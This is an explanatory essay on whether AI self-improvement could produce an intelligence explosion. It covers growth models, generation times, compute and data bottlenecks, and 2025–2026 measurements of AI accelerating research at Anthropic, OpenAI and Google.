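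An agent's ability, A, can keep rising in percentage growth rate yet stay finite at every date if it grows at a rate of A × log A instead of a power of A. Starting from A = 2, it would reach 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 quadrillion after four. This might happen if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Ord considers this case minor by itself, because a slight change to the equation would produce a different kind of growth.

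His more important argument is about generation time, the time one full round of the loop takes. An agent has to design, build and test a successor before the successor can contribute, but in the equations so far, every tiny gain helps immediately.

Suppose an agent's ability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If the growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after one year. If the agent instead makes its gains in yearly rounds, adding A² at the end of each, its ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. The same holds whenever rounds have a minimum length, however short.

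To reach infinity, the agent has to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. If the first round takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two months. If the rounds instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on, the total grows without limit. A million rounds would take about 14 months, but the agent would complete only finitely many rounds by any given date.

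Ord proves that reaching infinite ability in finite time requires only that the lengths of the rounds of improvement add up to a finite total and that ability, A, grow without bound as the rounds continue. Large gains per round can't compensate for rounds that shorten too slowly. If the nth round takes 1/n of a month and multiplies A by 2^A, ability grows extremely fast but is still finite at any finite time. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a month and adds only 1/n to A, ability becomes infinite after about 101 months. Solomonoff's 1985 model reaches infinity in a similar way, because faster machines shorten the wait for the next generation of machines.

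Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could approach zero. Among the loops that might improve an AI, developing a new way to manufacture chips takes decades, training a new model takes months, and rewriting the program around the model takes seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop producing improvements. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could rewrite their tools but not the language model they depended on.

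Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the rounds. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut the training run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to build a better model. In the equations, repeating this brings the length of training runs ever closer to zero, but each real run would still need some minimum time to load data and test whether the result was worth keeping.

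A minimum generation time changes the outcome a great deal. Suppose that each round improves an agent by 10% and makes the next round 10% shorter, and that the first takes a year. Without a minimum, the agent's ability becomes infinite after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, rounds shrink to that length after about 9.2 years, when the agent is about ten times as able as at the start. By year ten, it is about 23 times as able. From then on it improves by 10% a month, which is exponential growth at 214% a year, compared with 10% in the first year. By year 15, it is about 7,000 times as able as at the start.

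Ord considers it quite plausible that growth would follow roughly this path. It would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, become faster than exponential as AI shortened the rounds, and then settle into a much steeper exponential at machine speed. Eventually it would level off as the agent approached some limit on ability. On this account, exponential self-improvement is no longer a knife-edge case, because it requires only a fixed generation time and a constant percentage gain per round. The constant gain is still an assumption, and Jones's β is a reason to expect the gains to shrink.

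### What measurements can't settle

Suppose an AI company found that its best system improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, ability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It increases about 1,300-fold in a year but remains finite at every later date. Someone who considered only growth of the form kA^p would wrongly conclude from the accelerating growth that ability would become infinite at a finite date.

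Finite data cannot distinguish these cases without an assumption about the form of the equation. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the rate of improvement at all higher levels of ability, including levels no system has reached. Growth can speed up or slow down from one range of ability to another. Ord therefore treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

After one year, exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 lead to results about 10% apart. Nobody can measure an AI's general ability that precisely, which is an equally serious problem in practice. Most estimated returns ratios are so close to 1 that their ranges include values above and below it.

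Generation times are easier to measure, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them. These times would give some idea of how steep the later exponential could be. He also points out that self-improvement could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve didn't change, because an AI that made research ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year.

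### Choosing a scale

All these results also depend on what A measures. Progress that is exponential on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one, such as the scale used for chess ratings. Progress can also speed up on one reasonable scale while it slows down on another.

Switching to a logarithm doesn't affect whether growth reaches infinity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same moment. But some scales have a maximum. If an AI stops making mistakes, the average time it works before making one becomes infinite, while the percentage of tasks it gets right only reaches 100. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. His example is METR's time horizon, which could become infinite even if the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

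A Bayesian agent's learning can look very different depending on the scale used to measure it. For example, each day's evidence might multiply the agent's odds in favour of a true hypothesis by ten.

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (power of ten) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Odds in favour | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Probability | 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.90% | 99.99% |
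| Probability of being wrong | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

The log-odds rise in a straight line, so the odds grow exponentially. The probability approaches 100% without reaching it, while the probability of being wrong falls almost exponentially. The agent applies the same rule to equally strong evidence every day and hasn't improved itself, so exponential growth in its odds isn't a sign of self-improvement.

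Now suppose the agent does improve, and gets twice as much out of each day's evidence as it did the day before. Its log-odds go from 0 to 1, 3, 7 and 15, which is exponential growth plus a constant. Its probability still levels off as it approaches 100%, only sooner. Someone who saw only the probabilities might conclude in both cases that progress was ending.

Infinite log-odds are not remarkable either. In the bag-of-coins example, a single tail makes the agent's odds in favour of a fair coin infinite.

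Self-improvement should be measured on a scale where each gain helps the agent make the next one. Becoming surer of something it already believes barely changes the agent's bets, so it does little to speed up later improvements. The number of useful changes to its own code that the agent can find and check in a month is a better measure, because it corresponds to research labour in Jones's model.

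On that scale, checking gets harder as the gains get smaller. As calculated earlier, confirming a gain a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many test problems. This acts like a higher β, since each further step needs more work. Faster code offsets some of the extra work if the agent can run the tests on its own computer. But if it has to wait for people to respond or for an experiment to finish, its generation time can't be shorter than that wait, however fast its code is.

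## Compute, experiments and training data as limits on growth

A self-improving agent may have to wait for chips, experimental results or new data, none of which it can produce just by thinking. How much these waits slow it down depends on how far it can get with what it already has and whether it can help produce more.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, tools and training data, all for use on existing chips. In the chip design loop, it designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the chip production loop, robots build more chip factories and do the mining and transport those factories need.

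| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop could keep speeding up by itself | Possible improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip design | Weeks to start making a new design, about a year to make as many chips as already exist | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

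Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the percentages don't include human obstacles such as regulation. For the software figure, they assume a factor of 10^5 to match the human brain's learning efficiency, and another factor of 10^7 beyond that.

Robots building robots is the slowest feedback loop, but the most likely to sustain exponential growth. If robots can build everything that goes into a robot, twice as many robots can build twice as many more, so their number can grow exponentially without any new ideas. Software improvement could cause the most sudden explosion, but it is also the most likely to slow down, because each improvement has to be a new discovery.

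Bostrom thought a takeoff within hours or days was possible. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because training a model takes time and computing power is limited. Even with very aggressive assumptions, they expect a takeoff to last months.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, so growth could speed up even if the software loop is too weak to accelerate it by itself. But the extra chips need data centres, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

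### Why ideas may not be enough

AI researchers usually can't tell in advance which changes to a model will help, so they run experiments, and experiments take computing power. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. As the easy discoveries ran out, each new discovery would probably take more experiments.

How much a shortage of computing power limits growth depends on whether research labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. Bicycle frames and wheels are complements, since extra frames are useless without more wheels. Gas and electric heating are substitutes, since more of one makes up for less of the other. Labour can substitute for computing power if a clever researcher learns as much from ten well-chosen small experiments as a careless one learns from a thousand large ones.

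Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a standard formula from economics to AI research:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour. All three equal 1 today, and the two weights of one half reflect an assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K fixed at 1, progress can then never be more than 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast as today.

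| Elasticity σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If the elasticity between research labour and compute were similar, an unlimited supply of perfect AI researchers would make software progress only five or six times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.83, a thousand times the labour would make progress ten times as fast, until ideas became much harder to find.

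*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out when growth is explosive in each case if the supply of computing power is fixed. If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when the returns ratio exceeds 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, growth is explosive when the returns ratio multiplied by labour's share of research effort exceeds 1. This is why Ho and Whitfill's estimates fell to about a third of their original values when they assumed that computing power makes up two-thirds of research effort. If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, and in that case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

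### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee. With K for research computing power, H for staff, w for wages and r for the price of computing power, the model is

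ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power was 2.58. This implies that computing power per employee rises about sixfold when wages double relative to the price of computing power, so the two inputs are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Each such experiment needs more computing power as the models grow, so its cost rose faster than wages even though computing power got cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements, meaning that more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. The same companies' spending data therefore allow for an explosion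 or nearly rule it out, depending on whether research needs computing power in general or large experiments in particular.

The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio does no harm if it is always wrong by the same factor, but the estimates could be badly off if the true ratio changed over time. A different way of calculating the price of computing power also lowered the first result from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. Whitfill and Wu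 both co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

### Could researchers manage with fewer large experiments?

In a note on compute bottlenecks that it describes as rough, Forethought argues that estimates from factories are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. That already exceeds the maximum in the 0.71 row of the table, though the sample is very small and the figure is only opinion.

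Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, and those models are growing too.

Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have kept improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives figures consistent with this decline. The computing power used in a training run has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of full-size runs these chips can handle falls by roughly a fifth to a third every year.

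This is good evidence that progress doesn't require a fixed number of full-size experiments. But the computing power researchers had for small experiments grew every year, which it wouldn't in an explosion driven by software alone. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that better software could have the same effect as 100,000 times as much training computing power in under a year, without new hardware.

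### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Even if AI researchers could make discoveries with little computing power, they might need a lot of it to benefit from them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements had each made training less than twice as efficient. Even when they included published estimates for changes they couldn't test, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

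Much of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach higher accuracy. The Transformer's advantage grew with computing power alone, without any new invention.

Extended to the training runs of 2023, these trends could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the switch to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and amount of data, both of which help more at larger scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered a similar effect and judged it negligible. The 3,360-fold figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 29 million parameters. The experiments also didn't cover better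 training data or anything invented after 2023.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, an agent with a fixed set of chips could achieve less than past progress suggests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes algorithmic improvements that raise ability by the same amount on any computing budget from those that depend on scale, which may raise it much more on a large budget.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme case to illustrate how computing power can limit growth. Forecasters usually calculate capability by multiplying the quality of algorithms, A, by training computing power, T. Suppose instead that capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 increases capability from 100 to 10,000. Raising A further adds nothing unless T also increases.

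The same paper replies that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. An agent with a fixed supply would have reason to look for a different kind of algorithm, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

In a 2026 article on data bottlenecks, Forethought suggests that algorithms might improve half as fast if computing power for training stopped growing, which would halve the returns ratio and could "very plausibly" block a software explosion. Halving the ratio would put even the highest central estimate in the earlier table just below 1.

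### How much data current models need

The same article says that today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as a person ever processes. It gives no source, but an estimate supports the lower figure. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day for 20 years would process about 220 million. Multiplying that by 100,000 gives 22 trillion, which is in the range developers have reported for large models.

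The comparison is somewhat unfair to both models and people. A model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages from its text, far more than any one person knows. A person also learns from sight and touch, and evolution has already shaped the brain they start with, supplying part of the prior in Bayesian terms.

Such poor sample efficiency makes it hard for AI to learn anything on which little data exists. But it also leaves much room for improvement, because people learn from far less data. An agent could look for a more efficient learning algorithm without collecting any new data about the world.

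### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's article distinguishes three ways data can fall short. An AI learning to program might need more exercises like those it already has (quantity), solutions by better programmers (quality), or examples in a language it has never seen (coverage).

According to the article, the amount of training data probably won't limit a software explosion. More efficient software reaches the same ability with less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

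Data quality is a bigger problem. Developers can now improve their data by paying experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for AI to learn from. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that people and their products can readily supply. Above that ceiling, there are no better experts to copy, so AI has to create better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by practising on tasks where it can check the results.

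This is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works less well where answers are hard to check. The ceiling may therefore be a minor obstacle in mathematics but a serious one in a field such as politics.

Forethought also concedes that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for a large part of measured software progress. If so, forecasts that extend this progress beyond the human-quality ceiling are too optimistic. But data in many fields are already close to that ceiling, and if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

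Training data becomes scarce when AI invents something new. A model learns about Transformers mainly from the millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people have written since the original paper. If AI replaced the Transformer with something better, no such material would exist for the replacement. A few papers by the AI that invented it wouldn't help much, because its successors would need far more examples. The AI would have to generate a large and varied collection of them, which takes computing power. Forethought calls this extra requirement a "paradigm tax". An AI could therefore match people at research on familiar techniques, then fall behind them on techniques it had just invented.

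### Would progress still accelerate?

Forethought expects these problems to slow a software explosion but not to stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes. It argues that they would slow every stage by about the same proportion. For example, if AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence, a 50% slowdown would extend these stages to six months and a month and a half. The second stage would still be much quicker than the first.

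The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the handicap is a constant percentage. The table shows what happens if the percentage changes, starting from Chan and colleagues' forecast that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before.

| Effect of data problems | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
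| Every doubling takes 50% longer | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Every doubling takes a month longer | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| The handicap starts at nothing and multiplies the time by a further 1.4 at each doubling | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

A fixed delay, such as a month to collect results from the outside world, slows progress little at first, but no doubling can ever take less than that month. If the handicap grows, progress may never accelerate. In this example, growth of 32% per doubling is enough to prevent acceleration. With a returns ratio of 1.2 and no duplication of effort among researchers, 12% would be enough.

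Once an AI passes the human-quality ceiling, it has no better experts to copy at any later stage, so it is reasonable to assume a constant handicap. But people can set and check some problems that they can't solve. This help may fade as AI moves further ahead, which would make the handicap grow.

The amount of new training data needed to learn each new technique seems more likely to grow, at least for a while. After one new invention, most of what people have written about AI research would still be useful, but after five, much of it might be out of date. This growth would have to stop once all of the material was out of date. A system that could learn from fewer examples would also need less new data each time, and Forethought expects AI to gain this ability late in the explosion. The argument is therefore fairly convincing about the later stages. It is weaker about the early stages, when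 AI still learns inefficiently, and without acceleration in those stages the later ones might never come.

A commenter on the article raised a related objection. Good researchers have a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and they have to update that sense from only a few examples when techniques keep changing. The commenter thought there was a good chance that acceleration without more computing power would be difficult or impossible until AI could learn about as efficiently as people do.

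The article partly answers this objection. People could keep doing the parts of research for which little data exists, or AI could make up for poor judgement with constant checking and testing. Thousands of copies could also pool their experience of a new technique, which any one person would have had little time to practise. But people would slow down a process that otherwise ran at machine speed, and testing and practice use computing power. If AI needs a thousand experiments to learn what a person learns from one, the shortage of computing power gets worse. The objection doesn't rule out an explosion, but it suggests that people may first have to find a more efficient way for AI to learn.

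An AI that excelled at AI research would still have to learn other work. Forethought is optimistic about this because learning methods carry over to new fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train a network to play either. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, though Forethought expects competition to gradually overcome their resistance. Recordings also show only what people already know how to do, so they wouldn't shorten the 20-year wait to find out whether a drug prevents dementia.

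### What Benthall foresaw

The main limits under discussion are still the two that Benthall stressed in 2017, hardware and data. But he considered hardware only as a limit on how fast the agent can calculate. He didn't discuss the experiments an agent needs to find out which changes to its code work, although these may take most of its computing power. He also didn't consider that AI might speed up chip design and production, which could keep growth going after software improvements ran out.

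His analysis also treats code, hardware and data as separate factors, but each affects how useful the others are. A better learning algorithm lets an agent learn from less data, and some algorithms are much better than their predecessors only when run on a large computer. An agent that can reliably check answers can also use computing power to generate useful training data.

The need to spend resources testing new techniques is the limit closest to Benthall's claim that an agent can't intelligently improve its prior. A model trained on human writing starts with expectations suited to the techniques people have written about, and these may serve it badly when the techniques change. The model can improve its expectations by trying new techniques and learning from the results, but these experiments use resources.

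## What measured AI progress and forecasts show

Nobody has built the agent this debate is about, so the best evidence comes from large language models and the companies that develop them. These models are far from a small seed, and they don't improve by themselves. Chen and colleagues surveyed the research on self-improving AI and found few self-improvement loops that run without anyone auditing the results. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 can therefore show whether AI speeds up a development loop that includes thousands of people and a growing supply of chips, but not whether a few pages of code could start improving themselves.

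### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Researchers can ask a language model for probabilities and check whether they fit together, even though the model doesn't keep a list of hypotheses. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, asks for each probability in Bayes' rule separately. Suppose a model gives a claim a 30% probability, and gives a piece of evidence an 80% probability if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. After seeing the evidence, the model should give the claim a probability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If it answers 45%, its answers are inconsistent, whether or not the claim is true.

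Models did badly on several tests of this kind. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) showed a model 25 facts that supported a hypothesis it had given a high probability and 25 that contradicted it. If the two sets are equally strong, a Bayesian's prior should still affect the result, but the model's probability fell to 51%, as if it had no prior. Combining the prior and the evidence by formula gave 74%. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence made models less confident. By Bayes' rule, such evidence should have no effect, because it is equally probable whether the claim is true or false.

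Atkinson (2025), however, found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. The newest result, from Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, explains much of the disagreement. They tested whether models were self-consistent and whether the models could find a posterior that the researchers already knew. The models generally violated Bayes' rule, but they did far better when they could reason at length and run code. They could then closely approximate even posteriors that have no exact formula.

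So a current model can carry out a Bayesian update if it treats the update as a problem to solve, but it doesn't automatically reason this way about everything it reads. The improvement came from better computation on the same data, and an agent could make that kind of gain without outside help.

OpenAI has published a more direct measure of how well its models predict text, called log-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities, on average, to the actual next piece of a text. A model that always gave the actual next piece a probability of one in eight would have a log-perplexity of 3 bits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then began to improve with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI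 admits that it had little text to test on.

If the flat stretch is real, it is a problem for Benthall's use of prediction as a stand-in for intelligence. During those years, OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics and programming, mostly through training that came after they had learned to predict text. Benthall could reply that the models did get better at predicting which steps would solve a problem. But in that case, how well an agent predicts its original data is a poor guide to how far it can still improve.

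### The length of task an AI can complete

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it. They timed people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate at each task length. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of six-hour tasks and 20% of 36-hour tasks, its time horizon is six hours, even though the model itself may need only minutes for a six-hour task.

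Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the doubling time stays the same, the horizon will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028.

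The measurements are less precise than the trend suggests. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the plausible range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that AI went from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them and that none involves working with anyone else. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar. These objections are good reasons not to conclude that AI can do most jobs that take a person 27 hours. They cast less doubt on the pace of improvement,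 which Witkin says is similar at an 80% success rate.

Data from real work support this distinction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | Success rate in March 2026 | Success rate in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even in October, agents failed at more than half of the shorter tasks, so their time horizon on this work was far below 27 hours. But they improved quickly. In October, the success rate fell by 11 points when tasks were twice as long. If it falls by another 11 points at 8–16 hours, agents would succeed at those tasks about as often as they did at 2–4 hour tasks in March. The length of task they complete at that rate would then have grown fourfold in seven months, close to the pace METR found, though this extrapolates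 from two data points.

None of this shows that AI is improving itself, because rapid growth in computing power can produce exponential progress without any feedback from AI to AI research. To find a feedback loop, researchers have to look for progress that the inputs don't explain.

### Has AI sped up its own development?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for such progress. They examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025.

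The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one scale. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that new data, hiring or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

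This is the strongest evidence so far that the loop has begun to speed itself up, but it is hard to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said publishing it would help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research, according to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

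In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the pace of progress has changed, because Anthropic's unreleased models continue the steeper trend. He concedes that public models alone fit another explanation fairly well, which is that a single unusually good model, Claude Mythos, raised the scores once without changing the pace.

### How much extra research a doubled pace requires

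Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers for the pace to double. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. If total growth doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before if it used to provide half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to provide two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

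Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, with the speed of software progress proportional to the square root of each. Making software improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the current figure at perhaps ten times the labour.

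Anthropic's staff similarly estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The agreement is only modest support, since Cotra's figure depends on several assumptions and people may be poor judges of their own productivity. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, its own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects that they remembered earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. A commenter on a LessWrong post by METR's Thomas Kwa suggested that people could overestimate their gains because a team can test more ideas once code takes little effort to write, yet still find good ones about as often as before.

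If Cotra's figures are roughly right, ten times the labour produced only about twice the progress, which suggests that limited computing power and harder ideas are already slowing research. But a true speed-up of 2.5 or 3 would rule out the most pessimistic assumption considered earlier, an elasticity of 0.5 between labour and computing power, under which no amount of labour could more than double software progress.

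METR has since tried a more direct test. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) randomly assigned people one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This shows one link in the loop, that a better model helps people do AI research faster, and it doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. But it was a small pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure.

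### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration of its own AI research. The Russian outlet iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) ("Google announces self-improving AI"). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human input. People delegated 11.9% of changes entirely to AI in September, up from 7.5% in April. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 points a month before then.

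That is an increase of 30%, too small to be statistically significant over such a short period. It is compatible with no acceleration, but also with METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

In late November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He gave no measurements. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* ("Gemini 4 has made an enormous leap in quality") reports that he also attributed much of the gain to investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier. Google's parent company expected to spend about $205 billion on AI in 2026, so spending may explain some of the gain he attributed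 to self-improvement.

Real self-improvement can have a small effect. In an earlier example, from 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve, a system built on Gemini, made one important part of Gemini's own training code 23% faster. DeepMind said at the time that this shortened the training by 1%.

Self-improvement is also hard to separate from money because AI agents that do research need chips to run. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 per person. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. They evidently value the agents highly, but the company can add more only as fast as it can pay for chips to run them.

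### Where the models are still weak

Epoch AI's public index also rose quickly in the autumn. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally have taken about four months. The index can't show what caused the jump, since a model trained with more chips and one designed with more help from AI could get the same score.

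Models can also score higher without improving equally at everything. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in these fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work where answers are harder to check.

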